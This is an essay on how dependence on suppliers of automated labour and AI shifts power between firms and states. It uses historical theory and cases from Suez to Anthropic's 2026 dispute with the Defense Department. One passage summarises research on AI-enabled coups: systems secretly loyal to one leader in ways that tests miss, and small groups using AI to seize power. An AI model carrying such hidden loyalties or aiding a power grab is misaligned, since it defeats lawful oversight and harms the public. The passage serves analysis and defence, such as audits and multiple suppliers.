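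Russell argued almost the opposite of Engels, that economic power derives from law and armed force. Leaving aside the power of workers, he described economic power as the ability to decide who may stand on a piece of land and what they may bring there or take away. A manufacturer's power rests on the lock-out, because he can call on the state to keep people out of his factory. If the state lets strikers occupy the building, they begin to share its ownership. In a lawless gold rush, a miner with a bag of gold has no economic power until he deposits it in a bank, because anyone may rob or murder him first.

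Hale traced an owner's power to property law and distinguished it from a worker's power to stop work. Russell later argued that the owner's power depends on the soldiers who enforce that law. By his reasoning, owners who replaced workers with machines would need the state more than employers do now, because they would have more property to protect.

Software locks weaken that conclusion. Unlike stolen gold, a stolen tractor becomes useless to the thief when its code expires at the end of the month, even if the police never come. Soldiers could still force the company's staff to issue new codes if they could reach its offices. A company with its staff and servers abroad would rely little on the town's government for protection, but it would still rely on the government where it was based.

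Russell shows that property needs enforcement, but not that enforcers can do without production. He recognised this himself, writing that a country cannot fight without oil and cannot own oilfields unless it can fight. Persia had oil but no adequate army, while Germany had an army but would be helpless without oil. Near the start of the book, Russell also denies that any one form of power is the source of all the others. His chapter on economic power calls it "derivative", which is consistent with that denial only if he means that property needs force, not that force is enough by itself.

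Armies depend on production, and owners depend on force to protect their property, so neither economic nor military power can do without the other. In a particular conflict, it is more useful to ask which side would run out of what it needs first. Soldiers can seize an arms factory in an afternoon, long before its owners could raise an army, but a year later the soldiers may be unable to make shells because the engineers have left.

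Judging power by only one kind of resource can be misleading. Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might?* argues that military power needs a thriving economy, but that which of the two matters more depends on the context. It notes that after the Cold War some pundits expected economic strength to replace military strength, and Japan and Germany to dominate the world.

### Mann's four sources of power

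Mann treats ideological, economic, military and political power as separate sources, each with its own organisations and pace of change. He thinks no single source can determine the shape of a society, because the most effective power combines several. Weber distinguished only three sources. Mann explains in *An interview with Michael Mann* (Adereth) that campaigning for nuclear disarmament persuaded him to add military power as a fourth.

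Distinguishing military from political power helps to describe a coup. Generals may hold the capital but be unable to collect taxes in the provinces, while the elected government still has legal authority but no one to enforce it.

Mann divides state power again in his 1984 article. *Despotic power* is what rulers can do without negotiating with groups in society, and *infrastructural power* is the ability to carry out decisions throughout the country. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but had trouble reaching those out of sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power but a lot of infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot kill or expropriate opponents at will, but their officials can find and tax almost anyone. Mann adds that these states are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones, at least compared with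 most states in history.

His scheme shows what to look for when a government confronts a supplier, though it does not predict who will win. Legal authority, a working administration and obedient soldiers are three different things, and the government may have only one or two of them.

### Turning one kind of power into another

People can use one kind of power to gain another. Who Rules America, a website by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, notes that economic power can turn into political power and religious power can generate military power. But the people who pay for the new power do not always keep control of it. Caesar's creditors helped him gain power because they saw no other hope of repayment, and once in power he could defy them.

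The Fugger family of bankers lent Charles V most of the money he used to buy his election as Holy Roman Emperor in 1519. Charles let them collect revenues in Spain as repayment, so Russell oversimplifies when he writes that Charles then "snapped his fingers at them" and they lost their money. But Russell also quotes an estimate that Spanish kings never repaid at least four million ducats they borrowed from the family.

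These lenders lost their hold because they had already handed over the money, and the borrower now had soldiers. Charles would have found the Fuggers much harder to ignore if his army had needed a new code from them every month. A supplier of automated labour delivers work a little at a time, so it can still withhold future work.

### How governments give way without a threat

A supplier may have power over others without asking them for anything. Clayton and colleagues distinguish *relational power*, in which one actor gets another to do something, from *structural power*, in which an actor shapes the whole environment, for instance by setting the rules. Structural power can also come from holding a position that others have to take into account.

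In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how governments in market economies depend on private firms. Firms decide how many people to hire and what to build, but voters blame the government when jobs disappear. A government can forbid firms to do many things, but it can hardly order them to invest, so it has to offer conditions that make them want to. Lindblom's essay *The Market as Prison* (1982) compared the market to a prison because it punishes reforms automatically. If a new rule reduces profits, firms cut back to protect themselves, people lose their jobs, and the government learns to avoid such rules, even if the firms never meant to influence anyone.

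Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test the claim that every government in a capitalist economy must protect the interests of those who own its wealth. They found the claim false once the right taxes and transfers are in place, because private investment can then continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

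This can happen under a tax on the profits that owners take out and spend, but not on those they reinvest. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can earn 10% by investing it for a year.

| Tax on profits that owners spend | If the owner spends now | If the owner invests and spends next year | Change from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | +10% |
| 50% in both years | $50 | $55 | +10% |
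| None now, 50% from next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

The tax takes half of what the owner spends in either year, so investing is as attractive as before. The owner consumes much less, the government can give the money to workers, and investment need not fall.

The last line of the table shows the limit of the result. Przeworski and Wallerstein find that policies that do not reduce investment once in force still reduce it while people expect them. A party may have to campaign on such a tax, win an election and pass a bill, which could easily take two years. Meanwhile, owners spend their money or stop building, workers lose their jobs, and the government may abandon the plan before anyone can see that it would have worked. The government could shorten the delay by applying the tax from the day it is announced. The example also assumes that owners cannot escape the tax by moving abroad and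 spending their money there.

The model shows what governments could do but provides little evidence of what they actually do. Russell's observations of the 1930s suggest that wealth had real but limited influence. The rich in democracies had failed to destroy trade unions or, in Britain, to avoid heavy taxes. But Russell thought they could bring down a socialist government by engineering a financial crisis. He thought they won when the public was divided or baffled, but not when an issue was simple and the public had made up its mind.

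Voters could understand a law that banned suppliers from cutting off hospitals. Rules on who keeps a spare copy of a hospital's AI model, and when they may use it, would be much harder to understand, so suppliers might have more say over those rules.

### Bank bailouts

This influence can become very strong when a service, such as banking, cannot stop even for a day. On 7 October 2008 the chairman of Royal Bank of Scotland told Britain's finance minister, Alistair Darling, that the bank would run out of money within hours. He was asking for help, not threatening to punish anyone, but millions of people and firms relied on the bank for wages and payments, so the state lent it money and then bought most of its shares. The purchase cost £45.5 billion, and the government had lost about £10 billion by the time it sold the last shares in 2025.

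Lindblom's automatic punishment can work within hours. On 29 September 2008, the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue plan, and American share prices fell by 7% or more that day. The House passed a revised plan four days later. The traders who sold were trying to save their own money, and few can have thought they were lobbying Congress.

Being indispensable protected the banks' services much more than the people who owned and ran them. Royal Bank of Scotland's shareholders lost nearly all of their investment, and its chief executive lost his job. The US government put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. Regulators later made banks hold more capital, though critics of the bailouts still object that banks can take larger risks if they expect the state to save them.

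Iceland could not afford a full rescue, because its three largest banks had assets worth roughly ten times the country's annual output. Within days the government moved their domestic business into new banks, so that Icelanders could keep using their accounts, and left most of the losses with foreign creditors. A government can therefore let a company fail and keep its service running if it transfers the service quickly enough. Many countries now require large banks to plan for this. A similar plan for an AI supplier would have to specify who would run the model, on which computers and with which staff.

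### When a state can afford to take over a supplier

States can also turn political power into economic power by taxing a supplier, regulating its prices, requisitioning its machines in an emergency or nationalising the company. Clayton and colleagues note that any government can influence firms at home through taxes and regulation, but usually has to use threats or rewards to influence foreign ones. A state's power over a supplier therefore depends largely on where the supplier keeps what its machines need to work.

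A state that seizes a mine gets the ore, but a state that seizes leased tractors may not be able to use them. To run them, it also needs the codes, the AI model, enough computers and people who understand the system. When Germany took control of Gazprom's German subsidiary in 2022, it gained gas stores and a trading business, but Russia stopped supplying the company with gas.

Suppose the leasing company makes a demand that would cost the town $10 million a year, and the national government considers taking over the service instead. If the government's engineers needed 12 weeks to restart the machines, the stoppage would cost the town about $8 million. Even with some spending on engineers, the takeover would pay for itself within a year or two.

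If a clinic could keep its patients alive for only two weeks without a supplier's machines, the government would have to find nurses elsewhere or give in. The outcome depends mostly on whether people can hold out for as long as it takes to restart the machines. The government could send nurses to one town but not to every town at once, so it may easily defeat a supplier locally but be helpless against the same supplier nationally.

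Owners who expect nationalisation have little reason to maintain their machines or build new ones, much as they stop investing when they expect a new tax. The government could reassure them by promising full compensation, but it would then need the money to pay it. A company may also use its wealth to get favourable rules and use those rules to become wealthier still. Clayton and colleagues cite the economist Luigi Zingales, who calls this a "Medici vicious cycle". As a result, the law may no longer allow a government to take over a supplier by the time it wants to.

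The state can prepare to take over a company's machines by training its own engineers and keeping a working copy of the model. If that cut the time needed to restart the machines from 12 weeks to one, the company could not expect to gain much by stopping them, and would probably demand less. The government would still need someone to carry out the takeover, and if it leased its police robots and court software from the same company, the company could block the takeover by stopping those too.

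### When soldiers and officials are machines

Some coups have failed because soldiers refused to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of elite KGB units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Engels had hoped for refusal on a larger scale. He expected conscription to teach ordinary people to use weapons. Once they had a will of their own, he wrote, "the machine refuses to work", and the rulers' armies would break up.

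Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without the cooperation of the thousands of people it used to need, even in established democracies. They describe three dangers. A head of government or military commander could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI project could give systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use their help with strategy, weapons and persuasion to gain power step by step.

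The argument depends on AI that can replace most of an army or a civil service, but armies still consist mainly of people. Even with such AI, a group that controlled many machines might face other armed forces at home or abroad. Robots also need fuel, repairs and spare parts, and the people who supply these could still refuse to provide them.

Automation could also make illegal orders harder to carry out. A conscript may obey an illegal order to shoot because he fears his officer. An AI system trained to refuse illegal orders would not have that fear, and every copy could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build in rules against such misuse and to have systems audited for secret loyalties. This protection depends on who can retrain the system and whether anyone else would notice.

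The same reasoning applies to officials. Mann thinks that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power to gain despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as democratic Britain did. A ruler whose tax collectors and inspectors were AI systems might not have to give up infrastructural power in this way, because the systems would carry out decisions without needing to be persuaded.

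But Mann also observes that literacy, coinage and faster communications strengthened whole societies without necessarily shifting the balance between a state and its people. AI could leave that balance unchanged if courts, newspapers, opposition parties and rival firms could use systems as good as the government's. If only the government or a single company had such systems, the balance would shift.

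A state that rents its automated police or army would be like the trading cities that hired mercenaries. According to Russell, those cities were in constant danger of mutiny and treachery. Machiavelli advised using citizens as soldiers instead, but Russell thought this advice was useless for a small city-state. Small countries that cannot build their own advanced AI may have the same problem. Russell also expected economic factors to matter more in war as it became more mechanised, which would give the supplier even more power.

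Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one company supplied every police and army robot, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of them. With three equal suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's robots would affect a third of the total, and the rest could resist. This works only if the three suppliers do not depend on the same model or cloud operator. To avoid creating three rival armies, the state must also make all the machines answer to one lawful chain of command.

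Automation on this scale would remove several of the differences in the comparison table. Within seconds, a few technicians could stop a harvest, suspend a pension or send out a patrol, and they could target a single person. The harm would still differ, since being shot is worse than losing a pension. People could still challenge an order in court before anyone carried it out, as long as the judges were independent and the machines' controllers obeyed them.

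Russell expected all forms of power to combine in one organisation unless something counteracted this, and he thought that organisation must be the state. With automated labour, that organisation could also be a company, if the state could not replace the company's machines. To prevent this, a government would need enough police officers, judges and engineers to take over the company without using its machines, and enough food and medical care to last until they had finished. It would not need enough people to do all the work that machines do.

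## Cases in which economic dependence met law or force

Suppliers and lenders confronted governments long before machines could do jobs such as nursing. The largest body of evidence on these confrontations concerns economic sanctions, in which one government cuts off another's trade or money to try to change its behaviour.

### How often sanctions work

In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott examined 115 sanctions cases since the First World War and judged 40 of them successful, about a third. The 2007 edition counts 204 episodes and puts the success rate at 34%. The rate was 51% for modest demands, such as the release of a prisoner, but 21% when the aim was to stop a military adventure.

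Hufbauer and his co-authors scored each case from 1 to 4 for how fully the target met the demands, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A contribution score of 3 meant that sanctions had helped substantially, so a case could count as a success even if an army had also done much to bring about the result.

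In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes for sanctions and accepted only five, about 4% of all the cases, including the failures. He attributed 18 of the others to force, and in eight he found no sign that the target had conceded. Six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to decide.

Much of the gap arises because the two sides asked different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force, so he rejected any case that force explained better. Elliott replied that she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions helped, often alongside other measures. The company that leases machines to the town has no army, so Pape's question is the one that applies to it. A state that controlled automated labour could both cut off the supply and send soldiers, and the higher figure is probably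 a better guide to that case.

Neither count includes many cases in which the target gave way before anyone made a public threat. Suppose 100 governments each fear a cut-off, and 50 quietly concede. The other 50 refuse and suffer sanctions, and 17 of them then give in. The recorded success rate would be 34%, although 67 of the 100 had yielded. Even at Pape's rate, 52 would have yielded. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many disputes end at the threat stage, with larger concessions than those that reach sanctions. But private threats that fail and are then dropped leave no record either, so nobody knows how far off the published rates are.

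Sanctions also often cover goods that the target can buy from someone else, so an average over such cases is weak evidence about a supplier with no rivals. Individual cases are more informative about that kind of supplier.

### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal's operating company, whose largest shareholder was the British government. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with Britain and France. Britain and France then bombed Egyptian airfields and landed troops at the northern end of the canal. The troops were advancing when the two countries stopped the operation at midnight on 6 November.

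Britain depended on the United States for credit. It had promised to exchange pounds for dollars at a fixed rate. As traders sold pounds, its reserves fell by $279 million in November, to below the $2 billion the Treasury regarded as the minimum. Britain wanted to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the American government would not support a loan until the British agreed to leave.

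The other pressure was a shortage of oil, because Egypt had blocked the canal by sinking ships in it and saboteurs in Syria had cut a major pipeline. President Eisenhower said that those who had started the operation should be left to "boil in their own oil", and he held back emergency supplies.

Britain had nothing to withhold that the United States needed as urgently. It could have let the pound fall, but that would have hurt every country that kept its savings in pounds and might have ended London's role as their banker. On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw its troops. The IMF approved $1.3 billion of credit a week later.

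France had arranged its own IMF credit in October, before the invasion, and was more willing than Britain to carry on. It stopped because it could not continue without Britain. One country's economic dependence can therefore end a joint operation even when its ally has secured its own finances.

The ceasefire had other causes besides money. The United Nations had condemned the invasion, the British public was divided, and the Soviet Union had hinted at rocket attacks. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, also seems to have told colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million of reserves in a week, when it had lost nearer £30 million. The financial pressure explains the full withdrawal in December better than it explains the ceasefire, because by then the fighting had stopped and the loan was still on hold.

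### The East India Company

The East India Company, founded in London in 1600, had both economic power and an army. From 1765 it collected the taxes of Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers. Britain depended on it to govern India and earned large sums from duties on its tea. But the company needed the protection of the Royal Navy and a charter that Parliament could refuse to renew.

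In 1772 the East India Company ran short of cash and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends and began to supervise its rule in India. The company could still fight back, and in 1783 it campaigned against a bill, promoted by the minister Charles James Fox, that would have put commissioners named by Parliament in charge of its affairs. King George III let it be known that he would treat any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

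The victory did not last. Parliament created a board to oversee the company in 1784, ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and stopped it trading altogether in 1833. After much of the company's Indian army rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territory, officials and soldiers to the Crown.

The East India Company never turned its army on the British state. Its soldiers were in India, while its directors, its shareholders and most of their property were in London, within reach of the courts. Most of its British officers hoped to retire to Britain. The shareholders were also well compensated for giving up their claims, with a guaranteed dividend paid from Indian taxes.

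The British government could take over the East India Company as a working organisation in 1858 because most of its staff were willing to stay. But about 10,000 of the company's European soldiers went home when the government transferred them to the Crown without asking them. An AI supplier's engineers could leave much more easily than soldiers in Bengal could.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, within weeks of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Hackers had disabled its previous satellite network on the first day. Soldiers used Starlink to direct artillery and steer drones, and no other service had nearly as many satellites in low orbit.

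In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to the waters off Crimea, where it was sending explosive boats to attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and the attack failed. He said afterwards that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, but that he would have switched the service on if the American president had ordered it.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink coverage shut down around Kherson later in September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were advancing there. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service and an attempt to encircle a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November, so even if the report is right, the shutdown delayed the army but did not stop it from taking the city.

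SpaceX gave way in a dispute over money the same autumn. It had asked the US Defense Department to pay for Starlink service in Ukraine, which it estimated would cost nearly $400 million for a year, but Musk withdrew the request after CNN reported it. The department signed a contract for the service in 2023. Ukraine could do little to punish SpaceX, but the company earned billions from American government contracts and needed American licences for its satellites.

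In February 2025 the American government appeared to use Ukraine's dependence on Starlink as leverage. Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off the service while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. Ukraine signed in April, on better terms than the first draft, but the United States had also temporarily suspended military aid and intelligence in March, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any threat to cut off Starlink.

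### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court used Microsoft's email and office software. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an order allowing sanctions against the court's staff, and applied them first to the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Any American firm that served Khan then risked heavy penalties.

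The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had never stopped its services to the court. Both statements could be true if Microsoft disconnected Khan but kept serving the court, and the company acknowledged discussing his disconnection with the court.

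The American government held the power in this case, and Microsoft made no demand of its own. The government could use that power without police in The Hague or a judgment from a Dutch court. European banks and firms with American business also became reluctant to serve the sanctioned officials. The European Union has a law that can forbid its companies to obey foreign sanctions, but it did not apply that law in 2025.

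The court did not withdraw the warrants that year. In October, Handelsblatt reported that the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German public body. Email is easier to replace than nursing, and judges who dropped a case under pressure would have given up much more than convenience. Refusing still had consequences for the officials, and some of the sanctioned judges described losing credit cards and accounts with online shops.

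### China's rare-earth controls, 2025

Rare earths are metals used in small amounts in strong magnets, which go into car motors, missiles and wind turbines. According to the International Energy Agency, China refined about 91% of the supply in 2024 and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals were worth about $170 million that year, so spending was a very poor measure of the damage that losing them would cause.

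On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on nearly every country, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets, although it had enough steel, workers and customers.

The United States retaliated by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The two governments had already cut the tariffs they had raised against each other in May, from 145% to 30% on the American side. In the summer the United States lifted its export restrictions and China issued more licences.

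On 9 October China added five metals to its controls and claimed the right to license foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Three weeks later China suspended the October rules for a year, but not the April licence requirements. In return, the United States halved a separate 20% tariff and suspended, also for a year, a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms.

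Both sides retreated, but China kept the controls that had hurt most. It had also won concessions on security rules that American officials had long refused to negotiate. The United States began to build an alternative to Chinese supply. In July the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company planned to open its larger magnet factory in 2028, so until then China's need for American goods and customers would be the main protection for American carmakers.

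### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

The dispute most similar to the leased town example began over a contract for AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked with the Defense Department since 2024 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing. Analysts used Claude inside Maven, the department's main platform for intelligence data, which the firm Palantir runs.

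The contract let the department use Claude subject to Anthropic's rules. In September 2025 the department asked for "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to relax most of its rules but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* (2026), the department held that both categories have many grey areas and that it could not argue individual cases with a private company.

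On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would keep it out of military contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile if customers worry most about the suppliers they cannot do without.

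Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and ordered the company to keep supplying the military for up to six months. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude to the Department of War at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, until the department had replaced it (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Anthropic did not threaten to withdraw Claude during the war, so it never tested how much the department would have conceded to avoid losing it suddenly.

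Unlike the company with its monthly codes, Anthropic may not have been able to stop its customer from using what it had already delivered. It told the court that it had no access to its models once they were running on the military's systems, and could neither switch them off nor see how soldiers used them. The department's memorandum claimed that Anthropic could disable or secretly alter Claude, even during fighting. Anthropic could clearly train its models to refuse certain work before delivering them, and could decline to deliver newer ones. Because the field changes monthly, withholding newer models would gradually make a customer's old copy less valuable.

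The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person". The majority held that Claude's training could limit military operations even if Anthropic had no access to it and meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law did not apply to a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation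 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The war affected the legal case. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

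Replacing Claude took more than seven months. The department signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and on 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said Maven had switched months earlier, but people familiar with the work told the BBC that Maven analysts were still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran. The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude, over a month after its deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

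The department could do more than stop buying, as any customer can. A cancelled contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the designation also made other military contractors drop Claude from their defence work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates its losses in the billions, a figure no court has assessed. The company could evidently survive these losses, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

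Neither side had given way by December 2026. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the military's business. The department got AI from other firms, but not Claude on its own terms. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, but it had apparently not decided by early December.

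### When suppliers got their way

| Case | Who depended on whom | Was a substitute ready? | What the state with authority over the supplier did | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain on American credit and oil | No | Made the threat itself | Britain |
| East India Company, 1858 | Britain on the company to govern India | Yes, by taking over its staff | Took over the company | The company |
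| Starlink off Crimea, 2022 | Ukraine on SpaceX | No | Did not order SpaceX to provide coverage | Ukraine |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | The court on Microsoft and banks | For email, yes; for banking, hardly | Ordered the cut-off | Neither |
| Rare earths, 2025 | American factories on Chinese magnets | No | Ordered the restrictions | Both, in part |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The Defense Department on Claude | After about seven months | Penalised the supplier | Neither |

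These outcomes suggest that a supplier gets its way only when the customer has no substitute ready and the state with authority over the supplier does not stop it. The two clearest wins, at Suez and off Crimea, meet both conditions, as does China's partial success. The East India Company lost to a state that had authority over its owners.

A supplier can meet both conditions and still fail. The sanctioned officials could not easily replace their banks, and Washington was behind the cut-off, yet the court kept its warrants because they mattered more to it than what its officials stood to lose. When the target can retaliate, as the United States could against China, the supplier may have to settle for part of what it wants.

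The East India Company's victory in 1783 fits the rule less easily. Ministers tried to take control of the company, and it stopped them with the help of the king and the Lords. The rule arguably still holds because the state as a whole never intervened, but the company had helped to prevent it from doing so. A supplier with enough allies in government can influence whether the second condition holds. SpaceX, with its American contracts, and any AI company on which a government relies might have similar opportunities.

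These six cases cannot show whether the availability of substitutes or the hostility of a state matters more. In the Anthropic dispute, the department found substitutes and punished the supplier, so either could explain why Anthropic's position did not prevail. The most useful comparisons would be with a supplier that had ready rivals but faced no hostile state, and with one that faced a hostile state but whose customers had no other supplier. Russia's gas cut-off to Germany comes close to the first, but no supplier in the table clearly fits the second.

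The cases are also famous, and people remember confrontations better than quiet concessions. Anyone who judges whether a substitute was "ready" after learning who won can easily fit the facts to the rule. Seven months was soon enough for the Defense Department because Anthropic kept supplying it in the meantime. A fairer test would record disputes between AI suppliers and their customers as they begin, including those that never reach a court or a newspaper, and estimate, before the result is known, how long each customer could manage without its supplier.

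## When dependence amounts to domination

Suppose the leasing company never makes an unreasonable demand. Its fee stays at $20 million, the codes arrive every month, and its managers are fond of the town. Some philosophers would still say the company dominates the townspeople, because it could change its mind whenever it liked and they could do little about it. Others think whether it dominates them depends on the rules that bind the company, and a few would say people can be dominated even when nobody is in charge.

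### Power that nobody uses

The best-known account of domination is the philosopher Philip Pettit's. In his 1997 version, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. An enslaved person with a kind or lazy owner may go years without an order, but will probably spend those years studying the owner's moods. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports that Pettit later compared freedom to a set of open doors. Open doors are not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper could easily shut them.

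Many philosophers had followed Isaiah Berlin in treating freedom as the absence of interference. By that standard, the townspeople are free as long as the codes arrive. On Pettit's view, called republican because it revives an idea of liberty that goes back to Rome, they are unfree from the day the company could stop the codes with impunity. He suggests as a test that free people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A council that felt it had to entertain and flatter the company's regional manager before every renewal would fail this test.

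Pettit holds that only an outside check, not self-restraint, reduces domination, so a promise never to cut off a clinic does not reduce it until somebody can enforce the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes an objection by the political scientist Ian Shapiro. In his example, a playground bully could beat up any smaller child but is known to beat up only black children. Pettit's account seems to imply that the bully dominates the white children just as much, which is hard to believe.

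By the same reasoning, a company that had only ever punished towns for suing it would also dominate the towns that had never sued. This result seems less odd, because those towns may have avoided suing because they feared the company. If domination required actual interference, they would not count as dominated, and neither would a wife who avoids her husband's temper by flattering him.

### Lovett's conditions

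Many people have the power to interfere with others, so a theory of domination has to explain when that power becomes serious. In *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, Blunt (2015) draws four conditions from Pettit's and Frank Lovett's accounts.

1. The parties have a social relationship, meaning that what each does depends partly on what the other does.
2. One has more power than the other.
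3. The weaker party depends on the relationship. It may be able to leave, but only at an unreasonably high cost.
4. The stronger party's power is arbitrary.

The leased town meets the first three. It bargains with the company, and ending the lease would cost the town $35 million a year but the company only $2 million. By contrast, a household that could replace its robot vacuum cleaner for $300 would not depend on the maker, even if the maker could switch the machine off on a whim.

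In the town example, the company's power over the town equals what it would cost the town to leave, so unequal power and dependency may not be separate conditions. *A non-normative theory of power and domination* draws on social exchange theory, the tradition to which Emerson's equations belong, and defines domination simply as extreme inequality in the distribution of power. Its remedy is to make people's social resources as equal as possible. By that definition, the company's $33 million power advantage could be domination no matter how good the rules that bind the company are.

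Lovett dropped the requirement of unequal power in 2022, in response to the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who imagines two equally fast gunslingers in a place without law. Each could kill the other at any moment, so Schmidt says they dominate each other. The version of the town with the battery factory is similar, because the town and the company could each ruin the other and their power differs by only $3 million. There may be a great deal of domination in that town, in both directions, on Lovett's later view, but little on his earlier one. Callum Zavos MacRae objects that although the gunslingers depend on each other's will, they don't have the unequal status that made slavery a form of domination.

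### What makes power arbitrary

Philosophers disagree most about Lovett's last condition, that the power be arbitrary. A university library can fine its members and refuse to lend them books, but hardly anyone would say that it dominates them. Samuel Arnold and John Harris, in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), compare three views of what makes power arbitrary.

- It is unconstrained. In Lovett's version, power is arbitrary unless effective rules that everyone knows about reliably limit it.
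- It is uncontrolled. In Pettit's later work, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control how the holder uses it.
- Nothing forces it to track people's interests. Pettit held this view earlier, and Arnold and Harris defend it.

The library does not dominate its members under the first and third views, because it follows public rules that serve them. Under Pettit's later view, it avoids dominating them only if they also have some control over it.

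Suppose a published clause in the lease bars the clinic's robots from treating anyone who has sued the company, and an independent court enforces it exactly as written. On Lovett's view, the company's power is not arbitrary in this respect, although the clause may be wrong for other reasons. On the other two views, the power is arbitrary because the patients have no say over the clause and it works against their interests.

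Now suppose a foreign regulator that the townspeople cannot vote for reliably forces the company to treat everyone fairly. Lovett, Arnold and Harris would be satisfied, but Pettit would object that the townspeople still do not control the power over them. Arnold and Harris discuss a similar case, in which a person lives under Swedish law without a say in it. If that law reliably protects the person's interests, he or she need not count on the generosity of Swedish politicians.

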